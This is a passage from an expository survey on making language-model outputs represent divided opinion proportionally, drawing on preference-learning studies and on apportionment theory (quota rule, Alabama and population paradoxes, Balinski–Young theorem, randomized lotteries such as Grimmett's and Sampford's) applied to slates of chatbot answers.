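Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a version of Soft Preference Learning that needs no reward model, and compared it with DPO at different sampling temperatures. They generated 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of variety against three measures of quality. Their method offered a better trade-off than raising the temperature in all nine combinations, and beat every other sampling method they tried in six. As the temperature rose, DPO's replies eventually filled with strings that weren't words, while Soft Preference Learning's replies mostly remained readable.

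These tests show that replies became more varied, but not that each view appears in proportion to its support. A model could vary the doctor's name in a story, one of the features tested, while its political answers all favored the same side.

### Shares that comparisons cannot reveal

Both of these corrections assume that one set of rewards explains every comparison. Kim and colleagues don't make that assumption, and try to infer as much as possible from pairwise comparisons about the share of people who rank each answer first.

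Comparisons do not determine these shares, even without the tied rankings used in the previous section. In one of Kim and colleagues' populations, a third of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, a third Y, X, Z, and a third Z, X, Y. In another, two thirds rank them X, Y, Z and one third Z, Y, X. In both, X beats Y, X beats Z and Y beats Z, each by two to one, but Y is the first choice of a third of people in the first population and of nobody in the second.

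Collecting more pairwise comparisons would not help, because they contain too little information. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, so describing what share of a population holds each ranking takes five independent numbers, and pairwise comparisons provide only three. With ten answers, they provide 45 numbers, while a full description needs more than 3.6 million. Raters would have to supply other information, such as their first choice from the whole list.

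The comparisons do set an upper limit on each group. People who rank an answer first choose it over every other, so their share cannot exceed the answer's support in its worst contest. Kim and colleagues call this limit u_i and make each answer's probability proportional to it:

π_i = u_i / (u_1 + … + u_M),

where M is the number of answers. With only two answers, the limits are the shares themselves, and the policy is exactly proportional.

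The full rankings that the previous section assumed for the survey on income inequality show what happens with four:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first places | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Upper limit from comparisons | 55% | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Kim and colleagues' policy | 44% | 36% | 12% | 8% |

B gets too much because its only loss is to A, by 45 to 55, which sets its limit at 45 per cent. The limits add up to 125 per cent, so each group gets at least 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of its share.

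A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons alone, but it can be weak. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, where M is the number of answers. In the worst case, every pair of answers is tied. Any policy gives at least one answer a probability of 1/M or less, and the ties are consistent with a population in which half the people rank that answer first and the other half rank it last. With 20 answers, a group with half the population might then get its preferred answer in 5 per cent of the replies, a tenth of its share.

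Their rule achieves this limit, so no other rule can do better in the worst case. The two sides of a contest add up to at most 1, so the upper limits for any two answers do too. The M upper limits therefore add up to at most M/2, and every group gets at least 2/M of its share.

### Proportional shares or the Condorcet winner

An answer that beats every other in head-to-head votes is a *Condorcet winner*, and many voting theorists think a good rule should always choose it. Kim and colleagues show that this requirement conflicts with even a weak form of proportionality. With two answers, the more popular one is the Condorcet winner and must have a probability of 1, so the answer the minority prefers has a probability of 0.

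Developers can choose a balance between the two aims. Kim and colleagues multiply each limit u_i by e^(κ·u_i) before rescaling, where κ controls how strongly the policy favours the leading answer. At κ = 0 the policy is the one in the table. At κ = 10 it gives A, B, C and D about 76, 23, 0.4 and 0.2 per cent, and as κ grows further, A's probability approaches 100 per cent. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, has the only limit above one half, so a large enough κ always selects it.

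Kim and colleagues tested the rule first on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three sets of comparisons. One used simulated raters with favourite colours. The other two used replies that GPT-4.1 had written for two groups making up 80 and 20 per cent of the population. The groups were PhD students and elementary school pupils in the expertise test, and people who like friendly or unfriendly replies in the style test. *Win rate* is how often people prefer the policy's answer to one from a baseline, which was a random film for MovieLens and the untuned model for the rest. *Lowest ratio* is the probability of a group's answer divided by the group's share, for the worst-off group. The new rule's results are for κ = 0:

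| Test | Win rate, standard training | Win rate, new rule | Lowest ratio, standard training | Lowest ratio, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 77.8% | 59.9% | 0 | 0.49 |
| Colours | 85.7% | 61.6% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Expertise | 77.0% | 76.1% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Style | 84.8% | 84.0% | 0.38 | 0.50 |

For films, standard training means RLHF without a penalty, and for the language model it means DPO. The film test agrees with the theory. Under the new rule, the worst-off group got about half its share, well above the guaranteed tenth, but people liked the average recommendation less. By misreporting its rankings, a group could raise its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, but by less than 0.1 points under the new rule at κ = 1.

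The results for the language model are much weaker. With ten colours, exact comparisons would guarantee each group at least a fifth of its share, but the worst-off group got less than a tenth. This shortfall could not occur if the formula were applied exactly, so it must come from estimating the limits and training the model. With two opposed groups, the formula would match the shares exactly, giving a ratio of 1, but the measured ratios were only 0.14 and 0.50. In the expertise test, the rule hardly improved on DPO. Kim and colleagues blame noise in GPT-4.1's judgements of which group each reply suited, and describe their experiments as initial evidence.

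### When disagreement is noise, or one answer is right

All three corrections treat a divided vote as a sign that people want different things, but raters also make mistakes. If everyone prefers the same reply but clicks the wrong one a fifth of the time, the votes will split 80 to 20. A proportional policy would then give the worse reply in a fifth of cases. A high exponent would filter out such errors.

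The problem occurs in the data Slocum and colleagues used, where raters disagree on 37 per cent of comparisons and other researchers attribute much of the disagreement to random error. Slocum and colleagues found their method performed best between standard training (α = β) and the proportional setting (α = 1). Any setting between those two still favours the majority. With α = 0.5 and a neutral reference model, A would get 81 per cent of replies in the survey.

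A pooled split of 80 to 20 looks the same whether it comes from raters' mistakes or from a minority with a different preference. Asking each rater the same question twice would help separate the two, because random mistakes tend to change between attempts and settled preferences do not. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each item, which shows how divided the raters are on each reply. They would need repeated judgements from the same people to measure how much of that division is error.

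Variety can also reduce accuracy on questions with one right answer. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, standard DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. Their method scored 10 per cent higher on the hardest school problems, but only when the model had 128 attempts and needed only one correct solution. More variety also made the models less overconfident on factual multiple-choice questions, with similar accuracy. An exponent of 10 may therefore be too high even when a question has a right answer.

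Xiao and colleagues limit themselves to questions without a single correct answer, which avoids part of the objection, but developers would then have to sort prompts by whether they have one. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o for a similar task, and it classified 26,070 of about 35,000 real requests as open-ended. Most of these asked for creative writing, though. A request for a slogan, for example, has many good answers, but they don't correspond to groups of people with different views.

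Restricting the match to matters of opinion also means depending on the reward model where it is least reliable. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models agreed less with human ratings when annotators' preferences differed, even if the replies were of similar overall quality. So even a policy that reproduces the reward model's shares exactly could misrepresent how many raters hold each view.

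## What goes wrong when the number of outputs or the shares change?

A developer who knows exactly how many people hold each view still has to round the shares to whole numbers of answers on a slate. Slates vary in length, and the shares change when more people answer the survey. A rounding rule that looks sensible for one slate can give odd results after such changes, such as dropping a minority's answer because the slate has grown longer.

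### The quota rule

The *quota rule* requires every group to receive its quota rounded either down or up. *Lower quota* forbids giving a group less than its quota rounded down, and *upper quota* forbids giving it more than its quota rounded up. Hamilton's method always obeys both, because it gives each group the whole part of its quota and then at most one more seat. D'Hondt's method broke upper quota in the survey on income inequality, where A received five of the seven answers even though its quota of 3.85 allowed at most four.

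The quota rule directly guarantees little to a small group. On a slate of five, a view with 10 per cent support has a quota of 0.5, so the rule allows it either no answers or one. The upper quota helps small groups more, because it limits how many answers the largest group can get. With seven answers, A gets at most four, which leaves three for the other groups, whereas D'Hondt leaves two.

### A longer slate with less room for the smallest view

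Hamilton's method obeys the quota rule but can take a seat away from a group when the total rises. This is the *Alabama paradox*, and a rule that avoids it is *house monotone*. Suppose three views have shares of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7:

| | X (3/7) | Y (3/7) | Z (1/7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota with ten answers | 4.29 | 4.29 | 1.43 |
| Hamilton's allocation | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Quota with eleven answers | 4.71 | 4.71 | 1.57 |
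| Hamilton's allocation | 5 | 5 | 1 |

With ten answers, the whole parts of the quotas fill nine places, and Z gets the tenth because it has the largest remainder. An eleventh answer raises the quotas of X and Y by 0.43 each and Z's by only 0.14. X and Y now have the largest remainders and take both leftover places.

The group that loses a seat is always smaller than the groups that gain one. When the total rises by one and a group loses a seat, the others must gain at least two between them. No group can gain more than one, so at least two groups gain. A group can overtake the loser only if its quota grows faster, which means it is larger. The two largest groups therefore never lose a seat when the total rises by one.

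Congress used Hamilton's method from the 1850s under the name "Vinton's method". After the 1880 census, the chief clerk of the Census Office calculated the apportionment for every House size from 275 to 350 and found that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 but seven in a House of 300. *Apportioning Representatives in the United States Congress* (Caulfield) describes what followed. For two decades Congress chose House sizes at which Hamilton's and Webster's methods agreed. After the 1900 census, Maine's allotment switched between three and four seats five times as the House size rose from 382 to 391. Colorado would have received three seats at every size from 350 to 400 except 357, where it would have received two. The chairman of the responsible committee, who was unsympathetic to Colorado's Populists, proposed 357. Congress rejected the proposal and replaced Hamilton's method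 with Webster's.

Whoever sets the length of a slate has the same opportunity as that chairman. With the shares in the table, a developer could halve the number of answers for Z by adding one place, without altering any survey data. The paradox occurs only with certain shares, though. In the income inequality survey, no group loses an answer under Hamilton's method as the slate grows from one to twenty places.

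### More people, or one more view

The *population paradox* appears when the groups change size. In 1900 Virginia had 1,854,184 inhabitants and Maine 694,466. Over the following year Virginia grew by 19,767, or 1.07 per cent, and Maine by 4,649, or 0.67 per cent. Gölz and colleagues report that Hamilton's method would still have moved a seat from Virginia to Maine.

Both states grew, so this case breaks a strict version of population monotonicity that compares rates of growth. The weaker version only forbids a group that has grown from losing a seat while a group that has shrunk gains one. Hamilton's method can fail that too, as an invented survey of 1,000 people shows. The second row adds respondents, and the third returns to the original survey and adds a new view, W, together with an eleventh answer:

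| | X | Y | Z | W | Hamilton's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original survey: people | 455 | 395 | 150 | – | |
| Quota with ten answers | 4.55 | 3.95 | 1.50 | – | (5,4,1) |
| More respondents: people | 457 | 444 | 149 | – | |
| Quota with ten answers | 4.35 | 4.23 | 1.42 | – | (4,4,2) |
| New view: people | 455 | 395 | 150 | 130 | |
| Quota with eleven answers | 4.43 | 3.85 | 1.46 | 1.27 | (4,4,2,1) |

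When more people respond, X gains two supporters but loses an answer, while Z loses one supporter but gains an answer. Except in exact ties, this cannot happen if the same 1,000 people respond and some change their minds. X's quota would then rise and Z's would fall, so the comparison of their remainders could only move in X's favour. The paradox requires a change in the total, such as the 49 new supporters of Y, which lowers the quotas of both X and Z.

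Adding W produces the *new-states paradox*. Nobody who held one of the old views has changed their mind, and an answer has been added for W, but X still loses an answer to Z. The original survey had one answer for every 100 people. Now 1,130 people share eleven answers, or about 103 people per answer. Every old quota therefore falls by the same percentage, which lowers X's by 0.12 and Z's by only 0.04.

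When Oklahoma joined the United States in 1907, it received five seats, raising the House from 386 to 391. Congress had already dropped Hamilton's method, but recalculations showed that the method would have moved a seat from New York to Maine. A developer who adds outputs for a neglected viewpoint could shift the balance between two established views in the same way.

Hamilton's method produces all three paradoxes because it assigns the last seats by comparing remainders, and a change that scales all quotas together moves large quotas further than small ones. Larger groups can overtake smaller ones in the ranking of remainders when quotas rise, as in the Alabama paradox, and smaller groups can overtake larger ones when quotas fall, as Maine did twice.

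### Why divisor methods avoid the paradoxes

A divisor method compares quotients, and each group's quotients depend only on its own size. A longer slate extends the ranked list, so no group loses a seat. If one group grows and another shrinks, the first group's quotients rise and the second's fall. The growing group could then lose a seat only if the cut-off rose, and the shrinking group could gain one only if the cut-off fell, so both cannot happen at once. A new view adds its own quotients without reordering the old ones, so existing groups may lose seats to it but not to each other. In the invented survey, Sainte-Laguë's method gives (5,4,1) before and after the new responses, and (5,4,1,1) once W joins.

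Balinski and Young (1980), in *The Theory of Apportionment*, claim only that every divisor method *can* avoid the Alabama paradox, because whether it does depends on how it breaks ties. Under D'Hondt's method, all four groups in the survey on income inequality tie for the seventeenth answer. A program that draws new lots for each slate length could give group D that answer on a slate of seventeen and withdraw it on a slate of eighteen. Breaking ties in a fixed order prevents this.

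Buchanan and Zhen also report that only divisor methods avoid the population paradox, under some regularity conditions such as treating all groups alike.

### The Balinski–Young theorem

Divisor methods pay for this good behaviour by sometimes breaking the quota rule. Balinski and Young proved that the price is unavoidable, because no apportionment method satisfies both the quota rule and population monotonicity. Their proof assumed that a larger group never receives fewer seats than a smaller one. Gölz and colleagues removed that assumption with a short proof that uses five groups, ten seats and three sets of populations:

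| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: people | 824 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Quota | 8.24 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| After group 5 grows: people | 824 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 222 |
| Quota | 6.99 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.88 |
| After groups 2 and 3 shrink: people | 824 | 1 | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| Quota | 9.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Both changes start from the populations in the first row, where the quota rule allows group 1 either eight seats or nine.

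Suppose group 1 gets nine seats. One small group gets the remaining seat, and since all four are the same size, we can call it group 5. Now let group 5 grow to 222 people. The quota rule allows group 1 at most seven seats and group 5 at most two, so at least one seat must go to group 2, 3 or 4, none of which had a seat before. Population monotonicity forbids this, because that group gains a seat while group 1 loses at least two, and neither has changed in size.

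Suppose instead that group 1 gets eight seats and two small groups, labeled 4 and 5, get the other two. If groups 2 and 3 then shrink to one person each, group 1's quota rises to 9.02, so it must get at least nine seats, leaving at most one. Group 4 or group 5 therefore loses its seat to group 1, although none of the three has changed in size. Population monotonicity forbids this too, so neither choice works.

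Sainte-Laguë's method avoids the contradiction by breaking the quota rule. It gives group 1 nine seats at the start. After group 5 grows, it gives group 1 eight seats and group 5 two. No group of unchanged size gains a seat, but group 1's eight seats exceed the quota rule's limit of seven, which is 6.99 rounded up. Choosing a method at random does not avoid the contradiction, because the theorem applies to every method that could be chosen.

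The theorem allows rules that satisfy both the quota rule and house monotonicity, and Balinski and Young (1979) characterised all of them in *Quotatone Apportionment Methods*. Their quota method, which is biased against small parties, follows D'Hondt's list but skips any group that would exceed its upper quota. In the survey on income inequality, it stops A at four of seven answers and gives the seventh to B or D, which are tied.

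Such rules have to take later seats into account when assigning earlier ones. Gölz and colleagues consider four groups with one, two, one and two people. With two seats, giving one to each of the smaller groups obeys the quota rule. With three seats, each larger group has a quota of exactly one, so both need a seat, but only one is left if the smaller groups keep theirs. A developer who extends a slate one answer at a time could run into the same problem.

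Shortening a slate can also cause problems. If a method divides 24 seats as (9,6,6,3), one would expect it to divide eight as (3,2,2,1). Jones, McCune and Wilson (2023), in *Proportional Consistency of Apportionment Methods*, prove that Hamilton's method and the common divisor methods always scale down this way, but the quota method and its close relatives do not. They consider this property a form of consistency rather than fairness, since some heavily biased rules also have it.

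### Which half of the quota rule breaks, and how often?

D'Hondt's method never breaks lower quota. It starts with every quota rounded down, and lowering the divisor can only add seats, so it can break quota only by giving a group too many. Adams's method starts with every quota rounded up, and raising the divisor can only remove seats, so it never breaks upper quota but can give a group too few.

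Sainte-Laguë's method can give a group fewer seats than its quota rounded down or more than its quota rounded up, but it never does both in the same allocation, because the divisor moves in only one direction from its starting value. In the earlier example of a group with 60 per cent and three rivals with 13.3 per cent each, the large group's quota for five seats is exactly three. Sainte-Laguë gives it two seats, which is too few, and D'Hondt gives it four, which is too many.

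No divisor method breaks the quota rule when there are only two groups, and with three, Sainte-Laguë's is the only one that never does. Wunder and Cutrone (2025), in *Quantifying the Balinski-Young Theorem*, calculated how often the others do with three groups, treating every division of the population as equally likely:

| Seats | Adams | Huntington–Hill | Sainte-Laguë | D'Hondt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
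| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 13.1% | 0 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 4.9% | 0 | 5.7% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 2.0% | 0 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 0.3% | 0 | 7.7% |

The error always falls on the largest group. Adams and Huntington–Hill give it one seat fewer than its quota rounded down, and D'Hondt gives it one seat more than its quota rounded up. Huntington–Hill's failures become rare on long slates because its rounding points approach Sainte-Laguë's. D'Hondt's failures become more common, which is consistent with its bias staying the same number of seats as the slate grows.

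These percentages depend heavily on how opinion divides. With ten seats and a distribution that favours lopsided divisions, Adams breaks the rule 29.4 per cent of the time, Huntington–Hill 20.3 per cent and D'Hondt 5.6 per cent. When the distribution favours even divisions, the figures fall to 3.1, 0.4 and 3.0 per cent respectively. Developers would need to know which kind of division is typical of their survey questions before relying on any of these figures.

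In Buchanan and Zhen's figures for dividing US House seats among the fifty states after the 2020 census, D'Hondt's method gives California 54 seats for a quota of 51.995 and also exceeds upper quota for Texas and New York. Adams's method gives California 50 seats, which is below its lower quota, and also falls below lower quota for Texas and Florida. Sainte-Laguë's and Huntington–Hill's methods obey the quota rule for every state.

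A promise that every view will appear at least once makes violations more common. Wunder and Cutrone (2026), in *Probability of Quota Violations in Divisor Apportionment Methods with Nonzero Allocations*, study three groups of which one is tiny compared with the other two. With ten seats and a guaranteed seat for each group, Sainte-Laguë breaks the quota rule in 23.5 per cent of cases, Huntington–Hill in 25.7, Adams in 38.0 and D'Hondt in 11.1. As the number of seats grows, D'Hondt's rate falls to zero and Adams's approaches 38.6 per cent, while the other two approach 19.3. (The paper's abstract states the Balinski–Young theorem with house monotonicity in place of population monotonicity. That is a slip, since the quota method satisfies both house monotonicity and the quota rule.)

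Suppose three views have 80.5, 19.3 and 0.2 per cent support. On a slate of ten, Sainte-Laguë gives (8,2,0), or (7,2,1) if every view is guaranteed a place. The guarantee moves one place from the largest view to the smallest, leaving the largest with seven places when its quota is 8.05. With the same guarantee, D'Hondt's method gives (8,1,1), which keeps every view at or above its quota rounded down but leaves the middle view with one place instead of two. A developer who wants every view to appear has to decide which of the larger views should lose a place.

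### Which failure matters for a slate of answers?

If the length of a slate never changes and the shares come from a single survey, the paradoxes cannot arise. Hamilton's method keeps every group within one answer of its quota. D'Hondt's method is worse for minorities because, when it breaks the quota rule, it gives some group too many answers, and with three groups that group is always the largest.

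Monotonicity matters when the number of answers varies, for example when a phone shows fewer than a computer or readers can ask for more. Without it, a small group may lose its only answer when the slate grows. With shares of 44, 44 and 12 per cent, Hamilton's method gives each view one answer on a slate of three, but it gives (2,2,0) on a slate of four and (2,2,1) on a slate of five. The smallest view loses its answer and then regains it, although the shares are the same throughout. If readers can extend the list themselves, the answers already on the screen have to stay there, so the developer needs a house-monotone rule in any case.

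Under Sainte-Laguë's method, the smallest view gets its first answer on the slate of five and keeps it on every longer slate. It has no answer on a slate of three, where Hamilton's method would have included it. Monotonicity therefore makes a minority's presence predictable but doesn't give the minority more representation.

Sainte-Laguë's method therefore seems the better choice for slates of varying length, or for shares that developers update regularly, provided the developers can tolerate an occasional breach of the quota rule. The breach is most worrying when one view dominates and the rest of the population is split into small groups. In the second set of populations in the proof above, the dominant view has 70 per cent of the people and gets eight of the ten answers, while three views that together have 11 per cent get none.

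## Does choosing outputs at random treat small groups fairly?

Each of the three small views that Sainte-Laguë's method left out has a quota of 0.37 of an answer. An answer can't be split, but a lottery can give each view one answer 37 per cent of the time. Grimmett, in *Stochastic Apportionment* (2004), proposed such a lottery for the House of Representatives. A lottery is *ex ante proportional* if every group's expected number of seats equals its quota. This makes it fair before the draw, but the draw can still leave a group with nothing, so a fair outcome needs a separate guarantee, such as the quota rule.

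A lottery in which each group's expected number of seats equals its exact proportional share has no seat bias and gives every group some chance of representation, as Aziz notes in *Randomized Apportionment Methods for Exact Proportional Representation* (2025). It also reduces the effect of small population differences. In 2020, 89 more inhabitants would have won New York a whole seat, but under such a lottery they would have raised its expected number of seats by only 0.0001, according to Gölz and colleagues.

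### Independent replies are already a lottery

A model that draws each reply independently from a policy matching the survey on income inequality runs an ex ante proportional lottery. Over seven replies, A to D receive 3.85, 1.4, 1.05 and 0.7 on average. Gölz and colleagues analyse the same lottery for states, building it from Poisson processes, which are streams of events at random times. Each group gets its own stream, with one unit of time between events on average. They divide the times in each stream by the group's size, so that larger groups' events come sooner, and then merge the streams. The first h events each win a seat for their group. The next event belongs to group i with probability p_i, whatever came before, so the result is the same as h independent draws.

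This form shows why the lottery is population monotone. If the random times stay fixed while the populations change, a growing group's events move earlier and a shrinking group's move later, so the growing group cannot lose a seat while the shrinking group gains one. Divisor methods work in the same way, but they use the fixed divisors 1, 2, 3 and so on instead of random times. The lottery's guarantee depends on reusing the random numbers. If a model draws new ones after each survey, a growing group can lose an answer by chance.

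A divisor method stays fairly close to the quotas when its divisors are fixed, but can stray much further when they are random. In seven independent replies, the probability that D never appears is 0.9^7, or 48 per cent. The quota rule allows A three or four replies, but A gets five or more 32 per cent of the time and all seven 1.5 per cent of the time. All four groups stay within the quota rule in only 26 per cent of cases.

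These errors matter less over many replies. In a thousand replies, D's quota is 100 and the standard deviation is about 9.5. Independent sampling therefore comes close to proportionality on its own for a popular question, but it is a poor way to fill a short slate.

### Grimmett's method, step by step

Grimmett's method keeps the averages but never breaks the quota rule. It first puts the groups in random order, so no group's result depends systematically on its place in a list. Like Hamilton's method, it then gives each group the whole part of its quota. With seven answers, this step gives (3,1,1,0) and leaves two answers to allocate.

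The fractional remainders decide who gets them. Suppose the random order happens to be A, B, C, D. The remainders, 0.85, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.70, are laid end to end as intervals on a line from 0 to 2. A random number U between 0 and 1 then shifts the whole line to the right, and every group whose interval now contains a whole number gets one more answer. If U is 0.2, A's interval runs from 0.20 to 1.05 and contains 1, while D's runs from 1.50 to 2.20 and contains 2. The possible results are:

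| Random shift U | Groups that gain an answer | Allocation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | B and D | (3,2,1,1) | 15% |
| 0.15 to 0.70 | A and D | (4,1,1,1) | 55% |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | A and C | (4,1,2,0) | 5% |
| 0.75 to 1 | A and B | (4,2,1,0) | 25% |

The shifted line is two units long, so it always covers exactly two whole numbers. An interval of length 0.70 contains one of them 70 per cent of the time, wherever it lies on the line. D therefore gets an answer in 70 per cent of draws and misses out in 30 per cent. The chance that D is absent depends on the method and the number of answers:

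| Number of answers | Independent sampling | Grimmett | Sainte-Laguë | D'Hondt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 48% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For a single answer, Grimmett's method is the same as ordinary sampling. With ten answers, it guarantees D one of them, because D's quota is then exactly 1.

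A lottery that looks equally reasonable can be unfair. Grimmett warns against one that draws groups with chances proportional to their remainders and starts again whenever the same group comes up twice. In the example, it would give A an extra answer in 74 per cent of draws instead of 85, and B in 49 per cent instead of 40.

Guaranteeing that every view appears also violates ex ante proportionality whenever some quota is below 1. If D always gets one of the seven answers, the others share six, and their expected numbers fall to 3.67, 1.33 and 1.00. Grimmett suggests scaling the remaining groups by the same factor in this way, as long as they stay at or above their lower quotas.

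### Keeping a running total

Grimmett's method is not house monotone, meaning that a group can lose an answer when the slate grows. With the same order of groups and U = 0.78, a slate of seven is (4,2,1,0) and a slate of eight is (5,1,1,1), so B drops from two answers to one. Gölz and colleagues solve this with *cumulative rounding*, a lottery that assigns a whole sequence of seats at once. Each seat goes to group i with probability p_i. After any number of seats t, the group's total is t times p_i, rounded down or up.

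The procedure starts with a table of probabilities that has one column for each seat. It repeatedly raises some entries between 0 and 1 and lowers others until every entry is 0 or 1. In Aziz's example of one step, entries of 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.1 and 1 with probability 7/9, or 1 and 0.1 with probability 2/9. Either way, the total stays at 1.1, and the expected values stay at 0.3 and 0.8. Cumulative rounding adds entries that link the columns, so a group that wins an early seat becomes less likely to win the next few.

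In the survey, D gets exactly one of the first ten replies and one of the next ten, so at most 18 other replies can come between them. Under independent sampling, D is absent from a run of 18 replies 15 per cent of the time, and it takes 44 replies to be 99 per cent sure that D appears at least once.

The difference between repeated lotteries and cumulative rounding can be large when draws are rare. Political scientists proposed reducing the European Commission to 15 members, with a weighted lottery every five years to decide which of the 27 member states would send one. In a later simulation, they found that it would take 30 lotteries, or 150 years, to reach a 99 per cent chance that every state had sent at least one commissioner. Gölz and colleagues show that cumulative rounding with the same selection probabilities would guarantee every state a commissioner within 55 years.

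A deployed model would need memory across replies to do the same. This follows from the mathematics, though the work on apportionment does not discuss it. The service would have to detect when two users ask the same question, identify which view each reply supports, and share one count across all conversations. It could simplify the task by preparing a random order of twenty replies, with 11 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D, and storing only its place in the list. All quotas are whole numbers after twenty replies, so it could then draw a new order without breaking the guarantee.

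A simpler scheme is possible when slates are repeated. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) describes a lottery that uses only a few different allocations and can work without randomness when the same decision recurs. For slates of seven, its rule produces four allocations. Over twenty slates, it would use (4,1,1,1) twelve times, (4,2,1,0) five times, (3,2,1,1) twice and (3,2,2,0) once, which gives every group exactly its quota of the 140 answers.

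Cumulative rounding does not guarantee population monotonicity, and no lottery that always obeys the quota rule can. Fixing the random numbers turns a lottery into a deterministic method, which may give a larger group fewer seats than a smaller one. The stronger version of the Balinski–Young theorem proved by Gölz and colleagues covers such methods, though the original does not. Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment*, avoid the conflict by letting the total number of seats vary. Each group is given a random threshold between 0 and 1, and its quota is rounded up if the remainder exceeds the threshold. With the thresholds fixed, a group's seat count depends only on its own quota, so it cannot lose a seat unless that quota falls.

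To limit the variation, they pair the groups and set the second group's threshold in each pair to 1 minus the first group's. If A is paired with B and C with D, a slate meant to have seven answers has seven in 62.5 per cent of draws and six or eight in the rest. This variation would be hard to accommodate in a parliament with a fixed number of seats, but it would be acceptable for many slates.

### Which views win together?

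Lotteries that give each group the same chances can still combine the groups differently. For seven answers, the possible slates have these probabilities, with Grimmett's method averaged over all orders of the groups:

| Allocation | Independent sampling | Grimmett | Sampford |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1,1,1) | 5.8% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| (4,2,1,0) | 5.8% | 26.7% | 26.4% |
| (3,2,1,1) | 4.2% | 11.7% | 13.1% |
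| (4,1,2,0) | 4.3% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| (3,1,2,1) | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| (3,2,2,0) | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Any other | 73.7% | 0% | 0% |

These combinations matter when several groups share an interest. *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (Correa, Gölz and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical election for 11 seats in which three left-wing parties have 390 of 1,100 votes. Under Grimmett's method, they have no chance of a majority, whatever the order of the parties. Sixty left-wing voters then switch to the three right-wing parties, each of which gains votes. In one order of the parties, the left now has a one in ten chance of a majority. Its expected number of seats has fallen, but with the new remainders, all three left-wing parties can be rounded up together.

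*Threshold monotonicity* rules this out. If no quota falls within a coalition and no quota rises outside it, the coalition's chance of reaching any given number of seats must not fall. On a slate, for example, if B and C gain support while A and D lose it, the chance that B and C together get at least three answers must not fall.

Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity*, proved that Sampford's 1967 sampling method has this property. They used ChatGPT extensively to derive the proof. It settles a conjecture by Correa and colleagues, who had proved a weaker version covering only the chance that one exact set of groups is rounded up.

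Sampford's method also starts by giving each group the whole part of its quota. It then draws a group for the first leftover seat with probability proportional to its remainder r, and for each further seat with probability proportional to r/(1 − r). If it draws any group twice, it restarts all these draws. In the example, the weights for A to D are 0.85, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.70 in the first draw, and 5.67, 0.67, 0.05 and 2.33 in the second. Restarting after a repeat would normally distort the groups' chances, as in the unfair lottery above, but the different weights in the first draw correct this exactly, so D still gets an answer 70 per cent of the time.

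A stronger condition compares a coalition whose members all gain with another whose members all lose, while the remaining groups may move either way. It requires at least one of the two coalitions' seat totals to respond in the expected direction. Aziz and colleagues show that with seven or more groups, no lottery can guarantee this while also satisfying the quota rule and ex ante proportionality.

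It is still an open question whether any lottery can satisfy both threshold monotonicity and house monotonicity. Correa and colleagues show that Sampford's method is not house monotone. Cumulative rounding is therefore the safer choice for a slate that readers can extend. Sampford's method is more useful when the length is fixed and readers are likely to add related views together. Majority thresholds matter less for a slate than for a parliament, which needs majorities to pass laws.

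### One user sees only one draw

None of these guarantees makes every draw fair. With five answers, the quotas are 2.75, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and only one lottery satisfies both ex ante proportionality and the quota rule. It gives (3,1,1,0) half the time, and (3,1,0,1) and (2,1,1,1) a quarter of the time each. So in a quarter of draws, D gets an answer and C does not, although C has 50% more supporters than D. C's supporters could reasonably object that a lottery that is proportional on average does not help them in that draw.

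Gölz and colleagues point out that a fair lottery must sometimes give a smaller group more seats than a larger one, because otherwise a single seat would always go to the largest group.

Giving each group's answer to a proportional share of users treats the groups fairly, but it does not tell any one user how opinion is divided. One user in ten receives D's answer, with no sign that only a tenth of people agree with it, and the other nine never learn that it exists. Adding more users does not solve this problem, but a reply that reports what share of people hold each view would.

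A stronger answer to the groups' complaint is that a deterministic rule can repeat the same loss every time. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a state with a constant quota of 1.5 that receives one seat in every apportionment, and so always gets two thirds of its quota. Sainte-Laguë's method likewise leaves D out of every slate of five. Over a thousand slates, the lottery would give D's supporters their quota of 500 answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 16.

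This defence depends on repetition. It is strong for a chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times a day, and weaker for a parliament apportioned once a decade. It hardly applies to a statement that an organisation drafts with a model and publishes once.

Public acceptance of lotteries may also differ between seat apportionment and chatbots. Grimmett expects politicians to resist a lottery because a single seat can matter so much to a party, but notes that medical trials already assign patients to control groups by lot. Most chatbots already choose their words at random, so a proportional lottery would change the probabilities rather than introduce chance.

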